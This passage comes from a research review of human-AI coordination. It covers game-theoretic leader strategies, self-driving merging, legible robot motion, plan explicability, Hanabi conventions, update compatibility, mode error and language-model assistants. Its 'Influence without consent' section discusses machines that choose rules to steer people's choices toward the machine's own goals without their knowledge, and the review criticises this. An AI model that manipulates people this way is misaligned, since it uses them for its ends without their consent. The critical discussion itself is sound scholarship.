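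Littman and Stone tested them in four games, all of which pay 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if neither does. The games differ in what happens when only one cooperates:

| Game | Payoff for cooperating alone | Payoff for defecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance | 0 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 5 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Each pair played 30,000 rounds. These were the average payoffs over the last 5,000 with a learner that remembered its own previous action:

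| Game | A second learner of the same kind | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.81 |
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

In the assurance game, both leaders, Bully and Godfather, help the learner as well as themselves, because the players agree on which outcome is better. In Chicken, where they disagree, Bully always defects, and the learner finds that it gets 1.5 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting too. Godfather earns a little less than Bully, but the learner earns about twice as much as it does against Bully, because both players usually cooperate. An AI designed only to maximise its own payoff would choose Bully.

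A threat works only if the follower can connect the punishment to its own action. Against a learner with no memory of its last action, Godfather's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.95 to 1.38. Bully avoids this problem because it does the same thing every round, but two Bullies playing chicken would both defect forever and get 1 each. A stubborn AI therefore does well only if its partner adapts.

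### The case of driving

The game of Chicken gets its name from a contest between two drivers, and ordinary traffic has milder versions of it. Suppose a self-driving car and a human driver are approaching each other where two lanes merge. Each would rather go first, but would rather give way than crash.

Suppose the payoffs are 3.5 for going first, 1.5 for giving way and −100 for a crash. If *p* is the probability that the driver gives way, the car does better by committing to go only when 3.5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 1.5, which means *p* must be above about 98 per cent. A car with a very good model of human drivers might sometimes be that sure. But the car's commitment can't influence a driver who doesn't notice it.

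It is safer for a self-driving car to edge forward while it can still stop than to commit to going, and the same is true of a robot among pedestrians. But drivers who have learned that the car always stops can ignore its edging forward, because it isn't a real commitment.

Fast adaptation makes this problem worse. A car that brakes promptly for everyone who cuts in is a good follower, and drivers can learn from experience that cutting in works, without understanding the car's software, just as the people in the bar experiment learned to go right. Slower braking would take away their advantage but cause crashes. Designers could instead make the car brake at once to avoid a collision but give up its place more slowly when there is no danger.

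### Influence without consent

A car that plans to make a driver slow down is using her response for its own purposes without her agreement. Participants in the bar experiment were used in the same way. They had agreed to keep a bar short, but not to let a machine test how they responded and then adjust their incentives until their choices served its goal. The objection is that they had no chance to accept or refuse the arrangement that made those choices optimal. It is not an objection to coercion, since they made every choice freely.

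One reply is that every visible action influences other people. A car that brakes influences the driver behind it, and a car that waits invites others to go first. Chasnov and colleagues' first experiment supports this reply, because the machine had no model of the person and no plan to influence her, yet changing its speed moved people from −0.2 to 0.2. If influence is unavoidable, requiring consent to all of it would make sharing a road impossible.

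That reply shows that some influence is unavoidable, but not that every kind is acceptable. In the first experiment, the person's movement was a side effect of how fast the machine updated. In the third, the machine selected its rule because of where the rule would move her. Choosing an action for its effect on others isn't wrong in itself, since drivers do this when they use a turn signal. But a turn signal tells others something true that they can use for their own ends, while the machine's rule moved the person without telling her anything.

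A more useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. A turn signal passes easily. In the bar experiment, telling the participant that the machine was using *m* = (5/11)*h* would not have helped her, because her best position would still have been zero. But if she had known how the machine chose that rule, she could have resisted by moving further from zero whenever it lowered *L*. Lower values would then have produced worse results for the machine, though she would have had to accept a taller bar for a few rounds. To give her a real chance to refuse, the designers would therefore have to tell her how the machine learns from her, as well as what it currently does.

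Even that would not help a driver who meets a car for five seconds and can't negotiate with it. Individual consent can't protect drivers on public roads, so limits on what the car may aim for have to. Chasnov and colleagues make a similar argument about adaptive machines in general: when a machine's goals conflict with people's, it may be necessary to restrict its algorithms to protect people's safety, autonomy and well-being. Such a rule might allow a car to claim a gap by moving early and visibly, but forbid it to gain time by making other drivers fear a crash.

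## Can behaviour that is easy to read replace a person's model of the AI?

A driver can make room for a merging car without understanding its software if she sees early enough where it is going. Designers often can't count on people to learn about an AI, so some have tried to make its behaviour easy to read instead.

### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a movement can be easy to read. *Legibility* is how quickly an observer can infer the agent's goal from its actions. *Predictability* is how closely the agent's actions match what an observer who knows its goal expects. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

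Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, calculate both from a cost, *C*, which is low for movements that look efficient to the observer:

predictability = exp(−*C*)

The most predictable path to a known goal is therefore the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, they first estimate what an observer believes partway through the movement. If the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*, the probability she gives to a goal *G* is

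P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp[*V*(*S*, *G*) − *C*(path so far) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)]

P(*G*) is how likely she thought *G* was at the start, and *V* is the lowest possible cost of getting from one place to another. The expression in square brackets is zero if the path so far is on the best route to *G*, and it becomes more negative as the detour grows. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole movement:

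legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early on, when the observer most needs the information. One choice is the time remaining.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart. A robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them and reaches for the cup on the right. An observer expects the robot to favour short paths, measures path length in units of 10 centimetres, and at first thinks both cups equally likely. If the hand goes straight to the cup, it is only 5 centimetres right of the centre line at the halfway point. The left cup is then 4.4 centimetres further away than the right one, so the observer gives the right cup a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)), or 61 per cent. If the hand instead swings out to 15 centimetres right of the centre line by the time it is halfway to the cups, the difference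 grows to 11.4 centimetres and the probability to 76 per cent.

The table compares these paths with a much wider one that swings out to 50 centimetres. Its legibility scores average the three probabilities in each row, with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| Path | Probability of the right cup a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way | Legibility | Length | Predictability compared with the straight path |
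|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 54%, 61%, 73% | 0.59 | 41 cm | 1 |
| Slight swing | 61%, 76%, 81% | 0.69 | 46 cm | 0.65 |
| Wide swing | 78%, 86%, 87% | 0.82 | 99 cm | 0.003 |

### How much exaggeration helps

The wide swing has the highest legibility score, but a real observer might well think the robot was broken or reaching for something else. The formula can't represent this, because it divides all the probability between the two cups. Dragan and Srinivasa ran into the same problem when their search for the most legible path produced ever stranger movements, so they limited how inefficient the path could be.

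To find a suitable limit, they asked people to watch videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stop each video once they were confident which goal the dot was heading for. In the 297 usable responses, paths with a limit of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the direct path. Legibility was highest at a limit of 40 and didn't improve beyond that.

In a follow-up with 90 people, the video stopped halfway. Viewers were more confident, and more often right, with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. At 320, they were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal (p < .001).

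The right amount of exaggeration also depends on the scene. If there are three cups in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, any swing to the side suggests the wrong cup, so the straight path is the most legible. If there is an obstacle, the most legible path may pass closer to it than people expect. A swing directly towards or away from a person may be hard for her to see. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, points out that earlier methods did not account for this because they assumed an observer who could see everything.

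The robot also needs to know what looks efficient to the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people differ on this, and that the answer is especially uncertain for an arm with many joints. They suggest that the robot could learn what a person considers efficient from that person's demonstrations, or that people could get used to the way the robot moves. The second solution would still rely on people forming a model of the robot.

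Recent work tries to make robots exaggerate their movements only when it helps. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene was and leaving designers to set by hand how much the robot exaggerates. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends smooth, repeatable motion for ordinary work and more predictable motion as uncertainty increases. If movement can't make the robot's intention clear, the robot should give way or ask.

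### Making tea with a robot

Watching a dot is much easier than working beside a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, predictable motion took the efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated the direction of the cup.

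The main test was the third order in each round, when the robot reached for one of two cups that stood close together. People identified the cup a third faster with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and they were slowest with functional motion (p < .0001). When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, because the efficient path already made the goal clear.

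Identifying the cup sooner didn't clearly help people finish sooner. Fifteen of the 18 completed the order faster with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = .27). Videos showed that some people guessed the right cup early but did not fully trust their guess, so they looked back at the robot to check while they were collecting the ingredients.

The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so the experiment probably makes ordinary functional motion look worse than it is. They also made every movement last equally long, even though a legible path is longer than a predictable one, so the experiment did not measure any delay that the extra distance might cause.

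Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall. Their ratings of fluency, trust and other aspects of the collaboration tended to be higher for legible than for predictable motion, but the differences were not significant. Surprisingly, they also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined how the robot would move, then watched both motions without having to coordinate with it. About 70 per cent of the time, they chose the predictable motion as closer to what they had imagined. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who find a movement easy to work with come to believe that they would have expected it. A person's report that a robot behaved as expected is therefore weak evidence that she could have predicted its behaviour.

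One participant noticed that the robot always fetched the cups in the same order. In his last round, the robot used functional motion and its movement was misleading, but he still identified the cup almost immediately. He had a correct model of what the robot would do, so he no longer needed to read its movements.

Later studies have linked legible motion to greater comfort, trust and perceived safety, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). That paper examines people who supervise a robot and correct its mistakes. It describes the effect of legible motion on their corrections as largely unexplored.

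### Fitting the plan to the person, or the person's model to the plan

A robot can move clearly and still puzzle people with its choice of what to do. A plan is *explicable* if it is about as good, in the person's model of the robot, as the best plan she can think of. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) states the condition as

*C*ₕ(π) ≈ *C*ₕ(π*ₕ)

where *C*ₕ is the cost of a plan according to her model, π is the robot's plan, and π*ₕ is the plan she considers best. Explicability is close to predictability, but it concerns a sequence of actions instead of the path of a single movement.

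Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine in 40 seconds through the atrium or in 60 seconds along a corridor. A nurse believes that a locked door in the atrium will force it to turn back, so she expects that route to take 90 seconds. To her, the robot's best plan looks 30 seconds slower than the corridor. The robot can make its plan explicable by using the corridor, but it loses 20 seconds on every trip. It could instead tell her once that the door is open.

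In the second approach, called *model reconciliation*, the robot looks for a correction to the person's model that would make its plan the best one in the corrected model. In an example from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), a robot has to tuck in its arm before it can move. A person who doesn't know this sees a pointless extra step. To make the plan sensible to her, the robot only has to tell her about the requirement. Explicable behaviour is not an option here because the robot can't carry out the plan she expects, which is to move without tucking in its arm.

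To find the right correction, the robot has to know what the person believes about it. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) deals with cases where it doesn't. The robot offers an explanation, the person gives her assessment of it, and the robot uses that assessment to learn about her model before trying again. This takes more of her time but relies less on a correct guess about her beliefs. Either way, model reconciliation improves the person's model of the robot instead of replacing it.

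### Plans that are easy to complete

Even if a person knows the goal and finds the plan reasonable, she may need to know the order of the remaining steps. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores the beginning of a plan by how few ways of finishing it are possible in the person's model. This treats a sensible ending and an absurd one alike. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, give less weight to endings that cost more. If an observer has seen the first *t* actions, the probability that she correctly guesses the rest is

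P = exp(−β*c*) / Σ exp(−β*c*′)

where *c* is the cost of the actual ending, and the sum covers the costs *c*′ of all possible endings, including the actual one. A larger β means that she expects the robot to be more efficient. Fisac and colleagues call this probability *t-predictability*.

Suppose a robot has to clear four tables, and β is 1. If it starts with the nearest table, the three sensible ways to finish take 10, 10.5 and 11 units of effort, so an observer gives the easiest a probability of only 51 per cent. If it starts with a table in the far corner, the three ways take 10, 14 and 15 units, and the probability rises to 98 per cent. The robot might therefore accept a longer first trip to make the rest of its plan obvious.

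Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people, who watched a robot visit none, one or two of its targets and then predicted the order of the others. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with how often people were right (r = .87). People who saw one move predicted best when the robot had planned for an observer who would see one move, while people who saw none predicted best when it took the shortest route. Fisac and colleagues had picked layouts where they expected large gains, so the method would probably help less in an average layout.

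When the robot planned for an observer who would see two moves, people who saw both tended to predict the rest well, but several complained that its odd first moves were confusing, and some found them annoying. A plan that is clear to someone who watches from the beginning may still confuse someone who has to predict it in advance.

In a second experiment, 14 people each used a phone to steer a small robot in a room with a larger one. The larger robot visited five targets, and the person had to reach the third, fourth and fifth before it did to disable the sensors there. People succeeded more often when the larger robot's first move made the remaining order clear than when it took the shortest route (p < .001), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. The longer route was better for the team because the person needed to know which targets came next.

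### Avoiding private signals

Agents trained together by self-play can develop signals that outsiders cannot interpret. The problem is clear in the card game Hanabi, where players try to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they have to rely on a limited number of hints about colour or number.

Suppose that a player learns on the first turn that one of her cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if she can't see any other red cards, there is a 30 per cent chance that she can play it. If she and her partner have a convention that such a hint means "play this card", she can be much more confident, but a newcomer who doesn't know the convention would still put the chance at 30 per cent. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which hinting red means that the partner should play her second card.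 The colour then has nothing to do with the message, and a separate training run may produce a completely different code.

Off-belief learning prevents such codes by having an agent treat its partner's earlier actions during training as if a fixed strategy had chosen them, for instance one that acts at random. A random hint that a card is red reveals only that the card is red, so the agent can't learn to attach a secret meaning to it. The agent can still plan sensible future actions. The resulting strategy is *grounded*, meaning that it uses only what the actions reveal directly.

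Giving up conventions limits how well agents can play Hanabi, which was not designed to be mastered with grounded play alone. The grounded agents use up their hints quickly, and they sometimes play cards without knowing the colour because the odds are good enough. Developers can repeat the procedure, this time assuming that past moves followed the first agent's strategy. The second agent can then infer something from its partner's choice of one hint over another, and further repetitions produce more elaborate conventions.

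Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, use five such levels as a scale for measuring people's conventions. They use the hints and the visible cards to calculate the chance that a card will fail, then measure how much more often players succeed than expected. People did no better than the second level on the conventions that both they and the agents use. They also relied on conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did.

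These results suggest that an AI can reason at too low or too high a level. An agent at the first level doesn't expect people to understand hidden meanings, but it may also miss some of what their hints mean. An agent at the fifth level may expect people to infer more than they usually do. Avoiding private signals therefore makes an AI's actions easier to understand, but the AI still needs a model of the conventions people bring to the game.

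### Showing the AI's next moves

A screen can also display an AI's intentions. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded an agent playing Overcooked with other programs, then used the recordings to train a separate network to predict the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps. During play, arrows and icons on the kitchen floor showed the predictions. The agent's strategy did not change, so unlike a legible path, the display did not make the agent less efficient.

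Eighty-seven people each played ten games across five kitchens, with a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. One group saw trained predictions of the agent's next moves, one saw random predictions, and one saw none. The trained predictions significantly raised scores with both agents in four kitchens. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit came from the information rather than the presence of arrows on the screen. In the fifth kitchen, where the two cooks could divide the work so that their routes hardly crossed, the trained predictions made no difference.

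People who saw the trained predictions also felt better able to anticipate the agent than those in the other groups. They were no more satisfied with the agent, which is reasonable, since it behaved the same way in every group.

The predictions did not have to be very accurate to improve scores. When the agents played with people, the network correctly predicted between 60 and 87 per cent of the agents' moves. The lowest figure was for the self-play agent in a kitchen with many possible routes, yet scores improved there too. In seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, accuracy was lower with people than with programs, probably because people behaved in more varied ways. Displaying a prediction could also make it wrong. If the display shows the agent about to detour around the person, and she steps aside, the agent may take the direct route instead.

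The study did not include an agent trained to act legibly, so it can't show whether legible behaviour or a display works better. A display gives the person information that a movement might not reveal until later, but she has to look at it. Wang and colleagues slowed the game to five steps a second to give people more time. Their arrows showed only moves, so players still had to work out the agent's goal. They also warn that somebody could manipulate such a display to mislead people.

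### What the person still has to know

Legible behaviour can replace a model of the particular AI, but the person still needs some general assumptions about how it acts. To interpret a robot's reach for a cup, she has to assume that its goal is one of the cups and that it will move there reasonably directly. She already makes similar assumptions about people, so she doesn't have to learn anything about this robot in particular.

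Acting legibly makes the AI's task harder, however. The AI already has to predict what a person will do in order to adapt to her. Now it also has to predict what she will think it is doing, the kind of second-order expectation Lewis described. If that prediction is wrong, an exaggeration meant to help her can mislead her.

Exaggeration also requires extra movement every time, while a person may need to learn a routine only once. In the example with the cups, the slight swing adds 4.4 centimetres to each reach, or 44 metres over a thousand reaches. That may be worthwhile if the robot has a new partner every day, but with a colleague who already knows the order of the cups, it would do better to take the straight path.

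Readable behaviour helps only if the person sees it before she has to decide. In the earlier game with the heavy door, she chose how many boxes to carry before the robot moved, so even a perfectly legible approach to the door would have come too late. She could have learned that the robot would hold the door from a sentence beforehand or from past experience with it.

A legible movement shows where the AI is going but not what it will do if the person gets in its way. A driver may see that a self-driving car is trying to merge and still not know whether it will brake if she keeps going. She needs some idea of how the car responds to other drivers, and if that idea is wrong, she can make a dangerous choice even though she correctly saw that it was trying to merge.

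## What happens when people expect the wrong thing from an adapting AI?

A driver who has shared the road with self-driving cars for a year may have learned that they give way when she keeps going. If the manufacturer then changes how the cars merge, relying on that becomes dangerous, even if the cars drive better than before.

People form a model of the AI even though one-sided adaptation doesn't require it. At first, a person checks much of the AI's work, notices where it tends to go wrong, and settles on a rule for when to rely on it. The rule saves her effort because she stops checking the cases where she trusts the AI. Then the AI changes, because its developers update it or because it adapts to her. It now makes mistakes in different places, but she notices them only in the cases she still checks, so she may follow the old rule for a long time.

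### A better AI and a worse team

Suppose a clerk uses software that reads the amounts on invoices. Out of every 100 invoices, 80 are typed and 20 are handwritten. The software gets all the typed ones right and all the handwritten ones wrong, so it is 80 per cent accurate. The clerk has learned which kind it gets wrong, so she accepts its answers for typed invoices and reads the handwritten ones herself. She gets 18 of those 20 right, which brings their combined total to 98.

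The software then retrains on her corrections, all of which concern handwritten invoices. It learns to read handwriting perfectly but starts to misread the 10 typed invoices in foreign currencies. Its accuracy rises to 90 per cent. The clerk still reads the handwritten invoices herself and gets 18 right. She also still accepts all the typed ones, but only 70 of them are now right.

| | Software alone | Clerk and software, with her old rule | Clerk and software, once she knows the new errors |
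|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 98 | |
| After the update | 90 | 88 | 99 |

The update makes the software 10 points more accurate but the team 10 points less accurate, and the team now does worse than the software would alone. If the clerk discovers the new pattern, she can read the 10 foreign invoices herself and get 9 right, for a total of 99. The update would then be an improvement, and she would have half as many invoices to read as before.

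### Updates that keep what people can rely on

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem with people and with data in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), another account of the same work, describes an experiment in which people went through 150 rounds with advice from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The classifier was right 80 per cent of the time, and people gradually learned where it made mistakes. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with one that was right 85 per cent of the time.

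Teams improved when the new classifier kept the old pattern of errors, but did worse when it made mistakes in cases the old one had got right, despite its higher accuracy. After that drop, their performance levelled off again as the session went on. The old classifier's errors followed a pattern that people could learn, and the update could do this harm only to people who had learned it.

Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

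compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the invoice example, the old software gets 80 invoices right and the new software gets 70 of those right, so compatibility is 87.5 per cent. Accuracy alone doesn't determine compatibility. An update that raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent could keep every old success. Or, in 100 cases, it could correct all 20 old errors but make 15 new ones, which would lower compatibility to about 81 per cent.

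On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine learning did not produce compatible updates. Ordinary training gives an algorithm no reason to care whether an error is new. They therefore add a penalty for new errors:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for errors in cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes updates more compatible but can make them less accurate. Suppose the invoice developers have a second candidate that reads 7 of the 20 handwritten invoices correctly and makes no new errors. It is 87 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for the first candidate. If each error counts as 1, the first candidate's penalty is 10 + 10λ and the second's is 13, so the developers should choose the second whenever λ is above 0.3. If the clerk keeps using the old rule, the team gets 98 invoices right with the second candidate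 and 88 with the first.

This measure treats all old successes alike, but people rely on an AI for different things. A clerk who never handles foreign invoices would lose nothing from the first candidate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the update to each user. In a test where the "users" were categories in a data set, one version of the method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 72 per cent for "wife" and made it 21 per cent worse for "own child". Choosing the best version for each category avoided such losses, but the test did not involve people working with the updated systems.

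### When accuracy matters more

People don't always need to know when an AI will be right. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, asked 23 people to find and click buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar offered eight buttons they might need next, and every button also stayed in its usual menu. The toolbar contained the right button 50 or 70 per cent of the time.

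The researchers called a toolbar predictable if people could easily model its strategy in their heads, which is a broader meaning than the one used for robot movements. Their predictable toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. The unpredictable one changed at random, as a worst-case stand-in for an algorithm too complex to understand. Each person used both toolbars at both levels of accuracy. Asterisks mark the significant differences:

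| | Accuracy raised from 50% to 70% | Random toolbar made predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a set of tasks | 197 to 177 seconds* | 186 to 188 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% to 86%* | 79% to 78% |
| Feeling in control (out of 7) | 3.8 to 4.7* | 3.7 to 4.7* |
| Knowing when the toolbar would help (out of 7) | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.3 to 3.7* |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 3.9 to 2.6* | 3.4 to 3.1 |

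Accuracy and predictability both improved overall satisfaction, but only accuracy made people faster and got them to use the toolbar more. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction and use. But people were faster with the random toolbar at 70 per cent accuracy than with the predictable one at 50 per cent, and they found it more useful and less frustrating.

This is probably because a wrong expectation wasted so little time. People saw at once if the button wasn't on the toolbar and went to the menu. At 70 per cent accuracy, even somebody who always knew when the toolbar would fail could avoid only three wasted glances in ten searches. Eye tracking of a small sample suggests that predictability did prevent a few. People looked at the toolbar without finding the button 34 per cent of the time when it was predictable and 41 per cent when it was random.

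They also estimated the toolbar's overall accuracy almost exactly, at 50 and 69 per cent on average. They could therefore decide sensibly whether to look at it first, even if they couldn't tell when it would help. The clerk, by contrast, sees errors only if she checks the invoice, and her estimate of how well the software reads typed invoices is out of date.

### Losing track of the mode

In an aircraft, a wrong expectation can have serious consequences. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, examined this problem using a series of studies of airline pilots and their automated systems. These systems have many *modes*, or settings that change how they respond. Pilots have to choose the right mode for the situation, then keep track of which one is active and what the automation is doing.

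A *mode error* occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Suppose the same dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the rate of descent in another. At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means descending at about 800 feet a minute. If the pilot enters the same digits in the other mode, the aircraft may descend at 3,300 feet a minute. A pilot who understands both modes perfectly can still make this mistake if she is wrong about which one is active.

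The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* in *Behind Human Error* describes mode errors as joint breakdowns that require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. More training addresses only the user's part. Sarter and Woods argue that designers cause new kinds of error when they add modes without helping people keep track of them, and that highly autonomous systems have created new problems with mode tracking.

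This problem can be worse with an AI that adapts to its user. A cockpit display can show which mode is active, but an AI that changes a little after every interaction has no short list of modes to display. Someone who returns to the AI after a month, or shares it with a colleague, may give it an instruction they have used before and get a result they don't expect.

### The same score with a partner people dislike

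Wrong expectations can also make people dislike an AI without lowering the team's score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two programs, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules. The other program had learned to play by Other-Play, a method meant to prevent private signals, but some Other-Play agents still use a hint about colour to tell their partner to discard her fifth card.

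Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = .71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and considered it the better player. Three people scored 24 out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent. All three still strongly preferred SmartBot, although their totals over three games were 20 to 35 points lower with it.

Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner that plays by different conventions. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one person complained. Neither program changed during the study, so the players brought these expectations with them, probably from games with other people.

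The evidence that people prefer SmartBot is mixed. In the 2025 study with 241 people, Siu and colleagues found that participants rated SmartBot and an Other-Play agent similarly for teamwork. Participants gave some of the highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which avoids private signals, so people don't simply dislike partners that learned to play by themselves.

The larger study confirms that scores are a poor guide to what people think of a partner. Excluding games with a program that played at random, the team's score explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in teamwork ratings. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after the AI played a card, 43 per cent followed a card that the AI could have known was unplayable. Siu and colleagues point out that a good long-term move may look just as bad to a partner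 who can't see its purpose. They suggest training the AI to avoid such moves or telling people about them beforehand.

Just believing that a partner is an AI may also change how people work with it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams (p = .0001), although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The difference was not significant on easy tasks (p = .44). The expert may have behaved differently from an ordinary teammate, so the belief may not explain the whole gap.

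### Teaching people what to expect

If people learn about an AI from experience, the AI can try to choose experiences that teach them faster. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a robot arm that people steered by hand gestures. The arm had a *bias*, a consistent lag in one direction, which people had to discover and correct for.

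The robot needs a model of how the person's beliefs change, as well as of what she does. Tian and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of 12 people who were still learning to steer the arm. Nobody could record those people's beliefs directly, so the network looked for a sequence of beliefs that would make each person's commands sensible. The robot then planned its actions to maximise

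reward = −‖θ − θ\*‖² − ‖*u* − *u*ₕ‖²

Here θ is what the person believes about the arm, θ\* is the truth, *u*ₕ is her command and *u* is the command the arm carries out. The robot therefore loses reward when her beliefs are wrong and when it changes her command. It accepts the loss from changing her commands early on if this will reduce the loss from her wrong beliefs later.

An example shows why exaggeration can help. Suppose the robot's arm drifts 3 centimetres to the left on every move. The person at first expects no drift, and after each move she corrects her estimate by 20 per cent of the difference between what she expected and what she saw. After three moves, she expects a drift of about 1.5 centimetres, and she needs 16 moves to reach 2.9. If the robot doubles the drift to 6 centimetres, she reaches 2.9 in three moves, and the robot can then return to its normal 3-centimetre drift.

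However, the robot has to stop at the right moment. If it continued for ten moves, she would expect a drift of 5.4 centimetres. Someone who corrected their own estimate by 40 per cent each time would expect 4.7 centimetres after only three moves. Tian and colleagues used one average model of learning for everybody, and they suggest fitting it to individuals in future.

Ten other people then steered the arm with and without this teaching. When teaching, the arm exaggerated its bias at first, and people's commands were closer to the best possible ones than without teaching (p = .001). They did not notice any improvement in their performance (p = .69) or in their understanding of the arm (p = .30), perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The robot kept mixing its own commands with theirs throughout the teaching condition, so the study does not show that they would steer better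 without its help.

The arm's true behaviour stayed the same throughout this experiment, so what people were taught about it remained correct. If an AI kept changing, it would have to teach people again after each change, and they would have to unlearn what it had taught them before.

### When should an AI adapt less?

A change that people have to learn about is worthwhile only if the AI then stays the same for long enough. Suppose that relearning takes *n* cases. Compared with before the update, the team loses *L* per case during that time and gains *G* per case afterwards. If the next update comes after *N* cases, the total gain is (*N* − *n*)*G* − *nL*, which is positive only when

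*N* > *n*(1 + *L*/*G*)

In the invoice example, the team loses 10 correct answers per 100 invoices while the clerk follows her old rule, and gains 1 per 100 once she has learned the new one. To more than make up the loss, the software should stay the same for more than 11 times as long as she takes to relearn. If she spot-checks one typed invoice in 20, and one typed invoice in eight is now wrong, she will find the first new error after an average of 160 typed invoices, or about 200 invoices in all. Even if she could work out the pattern from that one error, the updates should be more than 2,200 invoices apart. Software that adapted to her corrections every evening might never stay the same for that long.

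Telling her what has changed would make *n* much smaller. Developers can run both versions on the same test cases and find the ones that only the old version gets right, which are the cases that lower the compatibility score. If these cases have something in common that she could recognise, such as foreign currencies, one sentence may be enough to warn her. If they don't, the developers have a stronger reason to prefer a more compatible update, even if it is less accurate.

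The toolbar could change after every click because *L* was close to zero. An AI should adapt much less when its errors can do serious harm and are hard to notice, as with a descent setting or the way a self-driving car merges. It can still adapt in ways that don't affect when people should rely on it. For instance, the invoice software could learn the clerk's preferred order of work without changing which invoices she needs to check.

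Keeping an AI stable is useful only if people can act on what they know about it. If the clerk hadn't been able to read the handwriting either, she would have had no reason to check those invoices. She would have accepted all the software's answers, and the same update would have raised the team's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent.

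## Do the results hold for language-model assistants?

The invoice clerk only has to decide which of the software's answers to check. Someone who works with a language-model assistant, such as a writing or programming chatbot, has to coordinate with it through conversation. She usually doesn't say everything she wants, so the assistant has to guess, ask, or offer a draft for her to correct.

Much of the earlier reasoning carries over to language-model assistants. If the user and the assistant are both working towards the document she wants, their conversation is close to a common-payoff game. Developers often train or test an assistant with a *simulated user*, a second language model playing a person. An assistant trained this way learns a best response to the simulated user. The simulated user has the same role as the behaviour-cloned cooks in Overcooked, but developers often create it by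 giving a language model written instructions, without training it on recordings of people.

Real users can also adapt. Someone whose assistant keeps producing stiff prose may start adding "keep it casual" to every request. Conversations recorded with one assistant therefore partly reflect how users have adapted to it, and retraining on them raises the problem of learning from behaviour that the system caused.

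### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Developers commonly train assistants by rewarding each reply on its own, which makes a question look worse than a complete answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. During training, the assistant proposes a reply, and a simulated user who has a hidden goal continues the conversation with it for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average, over such continuations, of

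result on the task + engagement − length penalty

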